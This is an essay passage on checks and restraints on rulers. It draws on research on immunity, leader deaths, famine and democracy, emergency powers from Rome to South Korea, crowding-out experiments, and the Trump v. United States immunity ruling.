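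Auditors can be corrupted too. The Brazilian agency recruits them by competitive examination, pays them well and sends them in teams, and they cannot choose what to inspect. Whoever checks the auditors would still need checking, but these safeguards make bribery more expensive, because anyone who wants a clean report has to bribe several well-paid people at once.

### Immunity from prosecution

More than 70 per cent of democracies give elected politicians some protection from arrest or prosecution. In *Immunity*, Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2020) measured the strength of this immunity for heads of government, ministers and legislators in 90 countries. They found that stronger immunity was associated with more corruption, even after they controlled for its usual causes.

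Reddy and colleagues' theory predicts that immunity can encourage honesty where courts lack independence, because it protects honest politicians from false charges. Suppose the courts' independence, β, runs from 0 to 1. Without immunity, a corrupt politician can expect to lose 100β to deserved punishment, and an honest one can expect to lose 100(1 − β) to smears and trumped-up cases. If β is 0.9, immunity saves the corrupt politician 90 and the honest one 10, so it makes corruption relatively more attractive. If β is 0.2, the savings are 20 and 80, so immunity rewards honesty. An earlier version of the study, covering 73 democracies, fits this prediction fairly well. It found a clear link between immunity and corruption where judges were independent, and an ambiguous one where they were not.

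Corrupt politicians might have written the immunity rules to protect themselves, in which case corruption would cause immunity. Reddy and colleagues reply that these rules are usually very old. Argentina's had hardly changed in 160 years. They therefore used the immunity in each country's first democratic constitution to estimate how immunity affects corruption today, and concluded that the link "could be causal". This method works only if the first constitution affects present corruption through immunity alone. A country whose founders were already corrupt may have chosen strong immunity and also passed on corrupt habits, and no statistical adjustment can fully separate the effects of the two.

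All comparisons between countries have some version of this problem, because no country has chosen at random whether to have independent courts. Restraints also tend to occur together. A country with honest elections usually has a free press and independent courts as well, so it is hard to say which of them keeps its ministers honest, or whether all of them depend on something else, such as a long peace or a large middle class. Corruption ratings also depend partly on what people hear. A free press publishes scandals that a censor would have suppressed, so restraint can make a government look more corrupt.

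### When a leader dies

A head of government's effect on a country is even harder to measure, because how well the country is doing also affects who governs. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* points out that coups are less likely when the economy is growing, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election in a recession.

Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office. A heart attack or a plane crash seldom has much to do with last year's growth, so any unusual change in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. According to Kellogg Insight's article on the research, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, 65 of the 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000 died in office from natural causes and 12 died in accidents.

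After these deaths, growth rose in some countries and fell in others, by more than chance would explain. The effect was strongest in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. This is probably because a new prime minister inherits the same parliament, courts and voters as the old one, and so cannot change policy much. By contrast, within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, his successors began dismantling the collective farms he had insisted on. The evidence that leaders matter less in democracies is weaker than it looks, because only 22 of the deaths were of democratic leaders, and a sample that small could easily miss a real effect.

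A ruler's death replaces the person without necessarily changing the restraints on the office. Jones and Olken therefore show how much depends on the ruler when restraint is weak, not whether restraint makes a country richer. In a 2004 draft, they wrote that growth appeared to improve after autocrats died, but the abstract of the published article does not repeat this claim, so it should carry little weight.

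### The benevolent autocrat

Modern admirers of Plato's expert ruler point to Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore or Park Chung Hee's South Korea to argue that a capable leader can make a poor country rich if nobody gets in the way. The finding that autocrats matter gives them some support, because a ruler must be able to affect a country in order to improve it. But it supports their opponents equally, because it also applies to autocrats who ruin their countries.

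Economists disagree about whether democracies or autocracies grow faster on average. There is less dispute that growth varies more among autocracies, which have had many of the fastest booms and worst collapses. Suppose restrained and unrestrained rulers both average 2 per cent growth a year, but a restrained ruler produces either 1 or 3 per cent and an unrestrained one either −2 or 6 per cent, with equal probability. The table gives income per head after twenty years, starting from 100.

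| | Bad ruler | Good ruler | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrained | 122 | 181 | 151 |
| Unrestrained | 67 | 321 | 194 |

Because growth compounds, the unrestrained rulers do better on average, and a defender of autocracy could fairly call this a good bet. But a country gets only one ruler at a time and cannot share the gains of neighbours with better rulers. For people who begin near subsistence, losing a third of their income may mean hunger, a harm that tripling it would not make up for. The example also assumes that the bad ruler leaves after twenty years. Voters would probably have dismissed him sooner, but without restraint he can stay longer.

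William Easterly, an economist at New York University, has criticised the habit of crediting autocrats with their countries' economic booms. He argues that people confuse the chance that a booming country has an autocrat with the chance that an autocrat will produce a boom. If eighty of a hundred poor countries are autocracies and twenty are democracies, and one in ten of each kind booms, eight of the ten booms will occur under autocrats. Autocrats will then seem better at producing growth, even though the democracies were just as likely to boom. People also remember the famous successes and forget the autocrats under whom little happened, and they tend to credit leaders with what a whole society has done.

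Luck makes it worse. *Leader Value Added*, which tries to estimate what each national leader since 1950 contributed to growth, notes that Jones and Olken's results imply a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points a year in leaders' contributions. On the usual bell curve, about one leader in six would raise growth by more than that and about one in six would lower it by more. But this says little about any particular leader, because growth also depends on harvests, wars and the price of copper. Suppose such things affect a leader's average growth rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best estimate of the leader's share of any unusual growth is then

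1.5² / (1.5² + 2²) = 0.36.

If an autocrat's country grew 5 points a year faster than expected, we should credit him with about 1.8 of them. Anyone who cites such a record as a reason to exempt him from restraint should discount it in roughly this way.

The same caution should apply to autocrats whose countries did badly, since some may only have taken power at the wrong moment. Economists tested this explanation and rejected it, finding that growth was significantly lower after such rulers took over.

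### Removing leaders, and failing to

Elections let us see what happens when citizens use a restraint. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet 2022, published in a leading economics journal in 2025) compared countries where the government narrowly lost a national election with countries where it narrowly won. Countries that changed leaders did better on several measures of performance and had less perceived corruption. Because the elections were close, this is better evidence than an ordinary comparison between countries. But it applies only to places where a government can lose and will leave if it does. The benefit may also come from new leaders being eager to prove themselves, in which case it could fade as they settle in.

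Populist leaders often try to weaken the checks on them. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020, and estimated how each country would have done without one. After fifteen years, income per head was 10 per cent lower than that estimate. The result depends on how accurate the estimate is, and voters often turn to populists when something has already gone wrong. Funke and colleagues also found that decaying institutions went together with less open economies and less stable prices and finances. A president who packs the courts may also impose tariffs, and the 10 per cent figure does not separate the damage done by each.

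### Famine and the vote

The Indian economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) and earlier work that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy, however poor. Famines usually kill a small part of the population, mostly people who can no longer afford food, and a government can prevent famine quite cheaply by giving those people paid work. A government that must face voters and newspapers has a strong reason to do so. Rulers never starve, so without that pressure they may not bother.

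Rulers also learn of problems through restraints such as a free press and opposition parties. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who were afraid to disappoint their superiors reported enormous harvests. No newspaper or opposition party could challenge the figures, and the government went on taking grain from villages that had none to spare. Tens of millions died between 1959 and 1961. India had repeated famines under British rule but has had none on that scale since independence in 1947.

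Critics object that Sen's claim depends too heavily on the word "functioning". Hunger killed people in Malawi in 2002 and in Niger in 2005, when both countries had elected governments. If Sen's defenders answer that these democracies were not functioning properly, they risk making the claim true by definition. They can also answer that too few people died for either case to count as a famine, but then the claim depends on how many deaths make a famine.

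Wealth could explain part of the pattern, since most democracies have been rich enough to avoid famine anyway. Sen replies that India and Botswana avoided famine after severe droughts while they were still poor. This is a reasonable answer, but it rests on only a handful of cases, and many poor autocracies have also gone decades without a famine.

Sen himself stressed the most serious limit of his claim, which is that India's democracy prevented famines but tolerated widespread malnutrition. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that the difference amounted to more deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had caused. Ministers fear for their jobs when newspapers report a famine, but newspapers rarely report the death of a child from diarrhoea after years of poor food. Similarly, Brazilian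 mayors stole less before an election but stored medicines no better.

Elections also protect mainly the people who can vote. About a million people died in the Irish famine of the 1840s, although the United Kingdom had a parliament, competing parties and a lively press. Few Irish people could vote, and constituencies in Britain elected most members of the Commons. The people who starved in Bengal a century later could not vote in the elections that chose the government in London.

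## When does restraint cost more than it saves?

Most of the officials who behaved better under restraint, in Brazil and in New York, were doing routine business. In an emergency, delay can kill people, and a rule written for ordinary days may forbid the only thing that would help. Locke, who had compared absolute kings to lions, devoted a chapter of the *Second Treatise* to this problem.

Locke argues that a ruler needs some discretion to act for the public good without the law's sanction, and sometimes against it. He calls this prerogative, "the power of doing public good without a rule", and gives several reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee everything, and the assembly that could change the law isn't always sitting and has too many members to act quickly. Applying a law rigidly can also do harm. His example is a fire that people could stop by pulling down the house next door, although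 the law forbids them to destroy an innocent man's home. He also wants the ruler to be able to pardon offenders, since someone may break the law by doing something that deserves a reward.

On this definition, a king who uses the power for himself is not exercising prerogative, so people who later limit him by law take nothing that was his. Locke even says a good prince cannot have too much prerogative. He thinks the English gave their wisest and best kings the most latitude because they saw that those kings generally used it for the public good.

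Locke repeats a saying that the reigns of good princes have always been the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because successors with other aims treat what the good prince did as a precedent. Charles I had used precedent in a similar way earlier in Locke's century. English monarchs had long called on coastal towns for ships in wartime. Charles demanded money instead, and from 1635 he extended the demand to inland counties, in peacetime. His judges advised him that the king alone decided whether the country was in danger.

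The earlier figures for good and bad rulers show how much precedent matters. Freeing a queen who is certainly good from restraint gains her country 4 units. If her successor inherits that freedom and has a one-in-ten chance of being bad, the country's expected outcome in the next reign falls from +3.4 to −11, a loss of 14.4 units. Freeing her is therefore a mistake if the chance that her successor will inherit her freedom is more than about 28 per cent.

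Locke also asks who should judge whether a king is using prerogative properly. He answers that if the king decides when parliament meets, there is no judge on earth, and the people can only "appeal to heaven", which in practice means resisting by force. He didn't expect this to cause constant disorder, because people would resist only when most of them felt the harm. But if rebellion is the only way to restrain a king, the restraint comes late and does a lot of damage.

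### Who decides that there is an emergency?

Some constitutions specify in advance who may use emergency powers and how those powers end. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt thought no such rules could bind the person who decides whether an emergency exists.

| | Who declares the emergency | Who uses the powers | When they end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship | A consul, usually at the Senate's request | The dictator he names | When the task is done, or after six months |
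| Schmitt's sovereign | The sovereign | The sovereign | When the sovereign decides |
| Modern emergency clause | President or cabinet | President or cabinet | When the legislature ends them or declines to renew them |

Rome limited its dictators to six months in office, and the arrangement held for about three centuries. In the most famous story, which is partly legend, the Romans called Cincinnatus from his farm in 458 BC to rescue a trapped army, and he gave up the dictatorship after about two weeks. Then, in 82 BC, Sulla captured Rome with an army that was loyal to him personally, and an assembly made him dictator with no time limit. He published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward. Sulla eventually resigned, but nobody could have forced him to. The limit worked while dictators commanded citizens who wanted to go home, and failed once soldiers depended on their general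 for pay and land.

Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by defining the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, meaning an emergency so extreme that the normal legal order no longer applies. He started from a premise Locke would have accepted, that lawmakers cannot list every possible emergency or specify what each will require. Somebody must therefore decide whether an emergency exists and what to do about it. Schmitt concluded that this person stands above the rules, since he decides when they apply.

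Emergencies don't justify unlimited power, for much the same reason that the legal argument for an unlimited sovereign fails. Even if somebody must decide that there is an emergency, somebody else can use the emergency powers and a third body can end them. In Rome, the consul who declared an emergency gave up power by doing so, which gave him a reason not to declare one lightly. Even if a law can't foresee an emergency, it can let a court decide afterwards whether there was one.

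Events in Germany showed what happens when one side can remove the others from the decision. Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, the president could issue emergency decrees and the parliament, called the Reichstag, could demand their withdrawal, but the president could also dissolve the Reichstag. In July 1930, the Reichstag voted down an emergency budget, and President Hindenburg dissolved it and issued a new decree. In February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the Reichstag building, he signed a decree that suspended freedom of speech and protection from arbitrary arrest. The decree had no end date, and Hitler's regime kept it in force until 1945. Schmitt joined the Nazi party in the spring of 1933, and in 1934 he published a defence of Hitler's murder of his rivals.

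Legislative approval failed as a check on emergency power in India in 1975. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had the president proclaim an emergency late one night in June, and the police began arresting opposition leaders before morning. Parliament approved the proclamation the next month, with many of its opposition members in jail. At the time, a single approval could keep an emergency in force indefinitely, and Parliament twice postponed the next election. The Supreme Court ruled that detainees could not challenge their imprisonment. Gandhi called an election in 1977 and lost, and her successors changed the constitution so that an emergency needs a two-thirds vote every six months to continue.

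A similar clause held in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024, banned political activity and sent troops to the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Some members climbed the fence, and within about three hours all 190 who had reached the chamber voted to end it. The soldiers withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law before dawn. Because of the clause, everyone knew what to wait for, as Weingast's account of constitutions would predict, but it might have failed if the soldiers had locked the doors an hour earlier.

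American law makes it hard for legislators to end a national emergency. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he can do alone, but Congress can end it early only by passing a law that he may veto. Reason's *Trump Realized He Can Just Do Things. Who Can Stop Him?* recounts how Donald Trump cited a 1977 emergency economic powers act in a 2019 tweet, with no result, then issued a series of directives under it in 2025.

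### Do laws or voters restrain a president?

If laws barely restrain a modern president, legal limits may cause delay without preventing much abuse. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule make this argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2010). *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* (Huq, 2012) summarizes their view that Congress and the courts lack the information and incentives to keep up with events. In a crisis, Congress gives the president broad new powers after the fact, and judges defer to him because they know he knows more. The statutes meant to control him are full of exceptions. Posner and Vermeule point out that judicial orders accounted for less than 4 per cent of releases from Guantánamo Bay.

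Posner and Vermeule still think that the need for public support limits what a president can do. In an interview with Stern (2011), Vermeule called modern presidents and their advisers "slaves to opinion polls" and said that presidents can mostly lead the public only where it is willing to go. Lawfare remarks that he and Posner therefore invoke Schmitt without really following him, since politics still constrains the executive they describe.

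Part of their theory explains why a president might restrain himself. Voters can't see his motives, so a well-meaning president looks for actions that a bad one would find too damaging, such as appointing opponents to his government or disclosing information. Suppose that the public's trust is worth 20 to any president. An independent inquiry might do 5 units of harm to an honest president through embarrassment and 50 to a dishonest one by exposing wrongdoing. Only the honest president would set it up, so voters can infer from his decision that he is honest.

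Huq replies that this works best on presidents who least need restraining. A president who means to abuse his office, and doesn't expect to win voters' trust, has no reason to imitate an honest one and may as well take what he can before the next election. Huq also asks why a president whom neither Congress nor the law can stop would need public support between elections. Posner and Vermeule answer that he needs it to persuade Congress to give him money and legal authority. But if he needs Congress to give him those things, the law does restrain him.

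The bank rescue of September 2008 supports Huq on this point. Treasury officials feared another depression, and the problem was too technical for most members of Congress. This should have been an ideal moment for the executive to act alone, yet Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee to ask House Speaker Nancy Pelosi for legislation. Congress also used its control of spending to stop Barack Obama from emptying Guantánamo.

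Public opinion has trouble restraining a president without institutions to inform and organise it. Voters learn about abuses partly through disclosure laws and public hearings, and whistleblowers risk prosecution. Elections also give voters a single choice with which to judge hundreds of decisions. In India's 1977 campaign, Huq notes, the government's forced sterilisation programme drew attention away from other abuses, including torture, and Gandhi's party soon returned to power. Sometimes the majority also supports the abuse. Public opinion helped to bring about the internment of Japanese Americans during the Second World War, so a president who followed it closely would not have protected them.

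Huq finds another difficulty in the theory. Posner and Vermeule say political restraint requires a sceptical public, but they also say much American suspicion of the executive, which they call "tyrannophobia", is overblown. If people took their advice to worry less, the restraint they rely on would weaken.

The second Trump administration has given both sides evidence. In August 2025, Trump said that as president he had the right to do anything he wanted. Executive Functions' *The Powerful, Resilient, Independent Supreme Court*, from mid-2026, reports that the Court ruled against him on tariffs, birthright citizenship and the independence of the Federal Reserve, and that his administration complied. The administration also withdrew National Guard troops from American cities four months after Trump's remark, when the Court refused to let the deployment go ahead. The Court's approval ratings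 were fairly low at the time, so its popularity alone doesn't explain why Trump complied, though voters may dislike a president who defies even an unpopular court.

The same article warns against reading too much into this record. The administration ignored or evaded some lower-court orders, and the Supreme Court was careful about when to rule against Trump and gave him many victories. More aggressive rulings early on might have led to open defiance. So we know that he obeyed the rulings the Court was willing to make, but not how many others he would have obeyed. That is still much more compliance than *The Executive Unbound* would lead us to expect, and public opinion is unlikely to explain all of it.

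### Do rules for knaves make knaves?

Restraint can also backfire by offending the people it restrains. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey (1997) raised this objection to Hume's maxim that a constitution should treat every man as a knave. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, he argued that distrustful laws can destroy the goodwill that citizens and politicians feel towards the state, an effect economists call crowding out. Frey still wanted a constitution strict enough to deter exploitation, but he thought it should convey trust. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) add that the usual arguments for strict constitutions, including the argument that bad rulers do disproportionate harm, leave out this effect.

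The usual case for restraint assumes that raising the expected penalty, *pL* in the earlier inequality *c* + *pL* > *b*, doesn't change an official's own aversion to wrongdoing, *c*. Suppose instead that *c* is 12,000 when her employers trust her and 5,000 when they don't. She refuses a bribe of 10,000 if they leave her alone. If they introduce a limited inspection with an expected penalty of 2,000, her total falls to 7,000 and she takes the bribe. A strict inspection with an expected penalty of 20,000 makes her refuse again. Limited restraint is therefore worse here than strict restraint or none. Bohnet and Frey found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment on contracts, which people honoured when enforcement was strong or weak but not when it was in between.

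*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Kosfeld and Falk, 2006) describes the best-known experiment on crowding out. The experiment paired students in Zurich as principals and agents. The principal first chose whether to leave the agent free or require him to pass on a minimum number of points. The agent, who had 120 points, then decided how many to pass to the principal, who received double that number. A purely selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal paired with one would do better to impose the minimum.

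Requiring a minimum was a poor choice for the principal when the minimum was low. When the principal could require 5 points, agents gave about 25 on average if left free and only about 12 if the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, they gave about 23 if free and 17.5 if controlled. Only a minimum of 20 roughly made up for the lost goodwill, with controlled agents giving about 25. Most of those who gave less under control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

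Other researchers have struggled to reproduce such large effects. *Hidden Costs of Control (2010)* reports three repetitions of the versions with low and medium minimums, with 364 participants, whose results "largely conflict" with the original. Control still annoyed some people, but mostly only slightly. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) describe the evidence from laboratories in several countries as mixed, since the benefits of control outweighed its hidden costs in some studies but not in others. They suggest that the institutions people live under may affect how they react. Crowding out probably happens, but nobody can yet predict its size in a new setting.

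### From employees to rulers

There are two reasons to doubt that presidents would react like these students. In the experiment, one person chose not to trust another particular person. A constitutional limit applies to everyone who holds the office, and its drafters may have died before the present holder was born, so he has little reason to take it personally. The students were also deciding how generous to be with their own points, whereas constitutional limits are meant more to stop a ruler from taking what belongs to others than to encourage extra generosity.

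The average gift is also a poor measure of how the worst agents behave. The minimum made people give something when they would otherwise have given nothing, and with rulers the worst cases matter most. In the earlier example, one ruler in ten was bad and did 200 units of harm if unrestrained or 20 if restrained. Suppose restraint offends good rulers so much that they stop achieving anything. The average result is then −2 with restraint, still better than −11 without it. Restraint becomes the worse choice only if resentment makes good rulers so harmful that they score below −10.

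The answer can change when officials have less power. If an unrestrained bad official does only 30 units of harm, the average without restraint is +6. Restraint then does more harm than good if it reduces a good official's contribution from 10 to less than about 8.9. So Frey's warning applies more strongly to head teachers and park managers, whose work depends on effort that no rule can compel, than to a president with an army.

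Crowding out also seems an odd reason to exempt a wise ruler like Plato's from restraint, since a ruler who starts taking bribes because someone audits him was not very firmly committed to honesty.

*In defense of knavish constitutions*, a *Public Choice* article, argues that politics makes people knaves under any constitution, and that guardrails cultivate virtue better than having none. Someone who has to explain her spending every year may come to care about spending well. Frey's preferred remedy, more referendums and popular initiatives, is compatible with this argument because it lets citizens overrule their politicians, even as it shows trust in citizens.

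### Why voters may want fewer checks

Voters sometimes decide that checks do more harm than good. In *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013) argue that a poor majority might reasonably remove checks, even though checks limit what a president can steal, because a president who gains less from office is cheaper for the rich to bribe.

Suppose, to simplify, that a president has promised to tax the rich 60 and spend it on the poor, and that breaking the promise would lose him support he values at 40. Without checks, he steals 25 of the 60 and the poor get 35. To make him drop the tax, the rich would have to offer more than 65, to cover the lost support and the money he would have stolen. That is more than the tax. With checks, he can't steal, so the rich need to offer only a little over 40, which is less than the tax. If they can organise a bribe,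 they gain by paying it, and the poor get nothing.

Let κ be the chance that the rich can organise the bribe. With checks, the poor can expect 60(1 − κ). They do better without checks if

35 > 60(1 − κ),

that is, if κ is more than about 42 per cent. In effect, the voters let the president steal so that nobody else can afford him. The full model likewise implies that voters are less likely to keep checks when the elite is well organised, and when inequality and potential taxes are high, because redistribution is then worth more to them.

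Acemoglu and his co-authors support the model with case studies of Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela, where voters approved new constitutions that strengthened popular presidents. Their 2011 version adds survey evidence on Latin American voters' attitudes. The evidence fits the model but does not rule out simpler explanations, such as voters' anger at the old parties or liking for a particular leader.

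The model applies to countries where institutions are already weak. If courts and newspapers make bribery difficult, κ is small and checks serve the poor well. The model also assumes that voters know how much the president will steal, but a president without checks may later steal more and make himself hard to remove. Venezuelans accepted a stronger presidency in 1999 and abolished its term limits in 2009. In 2024 their president claimed victory in an election without publishing the detailed results. Where possible, a better remedy is to restrain the rich as well, for example by prosecuting those who pay bribes.

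### Making discretion safer

Some decisions really cannot wait. Suppose that waiting for permission takes *t* hours and each hour costs *h*. If the ruler acts alone, there is a chance *q* that he does something wrong that others would have stopped, with damage *D*. Requiring permission first is worthwhile if

*qD* > *ht*.

If the council in Locke's town needs six hours to meet and the fire destroys a house every half hour, waiting for the council means losing twelve houses. Pulling down a house needlessly destroys only one, so the person on the spot should act. But many so-called emergencies last for months, and a legislature can usually meet within days. Once it can meet, consulting it does little harm, so the reasons for letting a ruler act alone at first seldom justify letting him continue alone.

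Emergency powers should lapse unless someone other than the person using them extends them. Charles de Gaulle took full powers in April 1961 when four generals attempted a coup in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but the French constitution let him decide when to give up the powers, and he kept them for five months. South Africa's 1996 constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a simple majority, but later ones need 60 per cent, so the government has to persuade more of its opponents to prolong the emergency.

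A vote on renewing a ruler's powers does little to restrain him if he can choose who attends. The German president could dissolve the body that reviewed his decrees, and the Indian government could arrest members of parliament. The French constitution forbids the president to dissolve the National Assembly while he holds full powers. Protecting legislators from arrest and keeping newspapers and courts open matters for the same reason.

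A ruler can also break the law openly and ask for forgiveness afterwards. In 1861, with Congress out of session, Abraham Lincoln enlarged the army and spent money without legal authority, then asked Congress to approve his actions, which it largely did. Aristotle's Egyptian doctors could similarly change a treatment early if they accepted the risk. This approach reduces Locke's problem of precedent, because the next ruler inherits the old rule and one pardon rather than a new power. But legislators may feel they have to approve what they can no longer undo, and the ruler takes no real risk unless someone can punish him if they refuse.

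Reviewing a decision afterwards is sometimes too late. A town can pay the owner of a demolished house what it was worth, but no later inquiry could repair the harm from a president's mistaken order to launch nuclear weapons.

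## Should rulers be immune from prosecution?

Many democracies today might find it hard to punish a leader who broke the law as Lincoln did. Immunity, which protects an office-holder from lawsuits or prosecution, has survived better than the other exemptions that rulers once claimed. The United States extended it in 2024.

### The king can do no wrong

English lawyers used to say that the king can do no wrong. Blackstone, writing in the 1760s, took the maxim to mean both that the crown had no lawful power to injure anyone and that nobody could hold the king personally answerable for misgovernment. The courts sat in the king's name and could not try him, so the House of Commons had to create a new court to try Charles I in 1649, and he refused to recognise its authority.

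Under the second meaning, the king had no power to order a wrong, so a servant who committed one could not plead the king's order as a defense. In 1678, the Commons heard letters in which the Earl of Danby, Charles II's chief minister, secretly sought money from Louis XIV of France. Charles had added a note approving the request. The Commons impeached Danby anyway and rejected the pardon that Charles gave him. Danby spent five years in the Tower of London. In 1701, Parliament barred royal pardons from blocking an impeachment, which in England could end in prison or execution.

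The maxim therefore moved punishment from the king to his ministers. This partly restrained the king, because a king who wants to raise an illegal tax needs people to collect it, and they are less willing if they may go to prison. But it did nothing about harm that a king could do himself.

### Kinds of immunity

Modern immunities differ in what they cover and how long they last.

| Immunity | What it covers | When it ends |
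|---|---|---|
| For official acts | Acts that belong to the office | Never |
| While in office | Private acts as well as official ones | When the ruler leaves office |
| In foreign courts, for a sitting head of state | Private acts as well as official ones | When the ruler leaves office |
| In foreign courts, for a former head of state | Official acts, with disputed exceptions such as torture | Never |

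Suppose a president shoots a man dead in a quarrel over cards and later sells a pardon. Immunity while in office delays both trials until he leaves. Immunity for official acts does not protect him from the murder charge, but it may protect him from the bribery charge for life. The first kind exempts him from oversight for a few years, while the second comes close to exempting him from the law's commands. Hobbes's argument that nobody can punish the sovereign without becoming sovereign supports only immunity while in office, since a former president is no longer sovereign.

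Immunity in foreign courts is meant to stop one country's judges from judging another country and to let leaders travel to negotiate. In 2002, the International Court of Justice ordered Belgium to cancel a warrant for Congo's foreign minister because serving leaders and foreign ministers are immune from prosecution abroad. Former leaders have less protection. British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, at a Spanish judge's request. In 1999, the House of Lords ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Chile, Spain and Britain had all joined the convention against torture. The British government later sent him home because it judged him too ill to stand trial.

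### Trump v. United States

A federal grand jury charged Donald Trump in 2023 with conspiring to overturn his 2020 election loss. No former president had faced prosecution for what he did in office. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that former presidents have some immunity for official acts. The majority divided a president's acts into three classes.

| Class | Immunity | Example |
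|---|---|---|
| Core constitutional powers | Absolute | Granting a pardon |
| Other official acts | At least presumptive | Discussing the vice president's duties with him |
| Unofficial acts | None | Perhaps a speech made as a candidate |

To overcome the presumption of immunity for the second class of acts, prosecutors must show that the charge would pose no danger of intruding on the executive branch's authority and functions. Courts may not ask about the president's motives, or treat an act as unofficial merely because it broke a law. According to the indictment, Trump had threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who would not support his claims of election fraud. The majority held that Trump was absolutely immune for his dealings with Justice Department officials, even if the investigations he wanted were shams. It left most of the other allegations to the lower courts. Five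 of the six justices in the majority added that prosecutors may not use evidence of immune official acts to prove a crime based on private acts.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, argued that a president who fears prison may avoid a decision that the public interest requires. In 1982 the Court had already protected presidents from civil suits over their official acts, for much the same reason, and Roberts thought that prison would frighten a president more than paying damages. He also feared that each president would prosecute the last. Nearly every president faces complaints that he failed to enforce some law, and a hostile prosecutor could turn such a complaint into a case under a broadly worded conspiracy statute.

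Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that criminal cases are much rarer than civil suits and much harder to bring. A prosecutor must persuade a grand jury, then prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt to a unanimous trial jury. She also noted that earlier presidents had expected no immunity. Gerald Ford pardoned Richard Nixon in 1974 on the assumption that Nixon could face charges, and the official who investigated the Iran-Contra affair examined Ronald Reagan's conduct on the same assumption. She argued that presidents had still acted boldly, and that "some amount of caution is necessary".

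Sotomayor objected mainly that the ruling made the president "a king above the law". She wrote that he would be immune if he ordered navy commandos to assassinate a rival, or took a bribe for a pardon. Roberts accused the dissenters of fear-mongering with extreme hypotheticals, and answered that a president can still be prosecuted for unofficial acts. But he did not explain why the immunity would not cover her examples.

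The evidence on whether the threat of prosecution makes presidents less bold is weaker than either side suggests. Earlier presidents knew they could be prosecuted, but since none had faced charges, they may not have worried much about it. Their record shows that a remote threat did not paralyse them, but it is little guide to how presidents would act if prosecutions were frequent.

Even if the fear is serious, immunity isn't necessary. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, also dissenting, distinguished immunity, which means the law doesn't apply to a person, from a defence, which means the law applies but the person's conduct was justified. A police officer who speeds after a robber has a defence. A similar defence would protect a president who ordered a lawful military strike, but not one who had a rival killed. The majority objected that the prospect of a long trial could make a president too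 cautious, even if it would end in acquittal. That is a good reason for judges to rule on such defences early, but a weak reason to protect guilty presidents as well as innocent ones.

The American arrangement also lacks a safeguard the English one had. The president's subordinates are still liable, as Danby was, but he can pardon them for any federal crime, and the courts may not examine his reasons. A pardon can't stop an impeachment, but in America impeachment can only remove officials and bar them from future office.

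### The ruling in the courts

Nobody has decided how the three classes apply to most of the indictment. Federal prosecutors dropped the case after Trump won the 2024 election, because the Justice Department does not prosecute sitting presidents. Only one of the four criminal cases he faced as a candidate reached trial. In May 2024, shortly before the Supreme Court ruled, a New York jury convicted him on 34 counts of falsifying business records to hide a payment to Stormy Daniels, an adult-film actress. The judge later imposed no punishment.

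Paying hush money looks like a private act, so Trump's appeal has focused largely on the evidence used at trial. Schonfeld reports in *Appeals court questions if Trump's conviction survives presidential immunity* that the jury saw tweets Trump had posted as president. It also heard a former aide, Hope Hicks, recall him telling her in the White House that it "would have been bad" for the story to come out before the election. Prosecutors told the jury that this remark was devastating, but they now argue that any mistake in letting the jury hear it was harmless. In November 2026, one of the appeal judges asked, "Is that so important, or was it not so important?"

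Trump has also tried to move the case to federal court. The Los Angeles Times' *Appeals court gives Trump another shot at erasing his hush money conviction* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court told Judge Alvin Hellerstein in November 2025 to consider whether the prosecution had relied on official acts. Hellerstein refused the move again in August 2026, writing that hush money and cover-ups of embarrassments were not part of presidential immunity. According to ABC Audio's *Trump granted new chance to potentially erase his hush money case* (2026), the appeals court overruled him on 23 November, holding that a conviction does not automatically prevent a move to federal court and that Trump had good cause to ask late. It asked the state courts to halt Trump's state appeal in the meantime. The only conviction affected by the Supreme Court's decision is therefore still in doubt more than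 two years later.

### Three convicted presidents

Other countries have gone further in punishing former leaders. South Korean courts have dealt severely with Yoon Suk Yeol, who declared martial law in December 2024. The constitution protects a sitting president from criminal charges except for insurrection or treason, so prosecutors could charge him with insurrection while he was still in office. Arresting him was harder because his security service barricaded the presidential residence. He argued that the agency seeking his arrest had no authority to investigate insurrection. The Korea Herald's *Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* reports that the judges rejected this argument because the agency had found the evidence while investigating an abuse of power.

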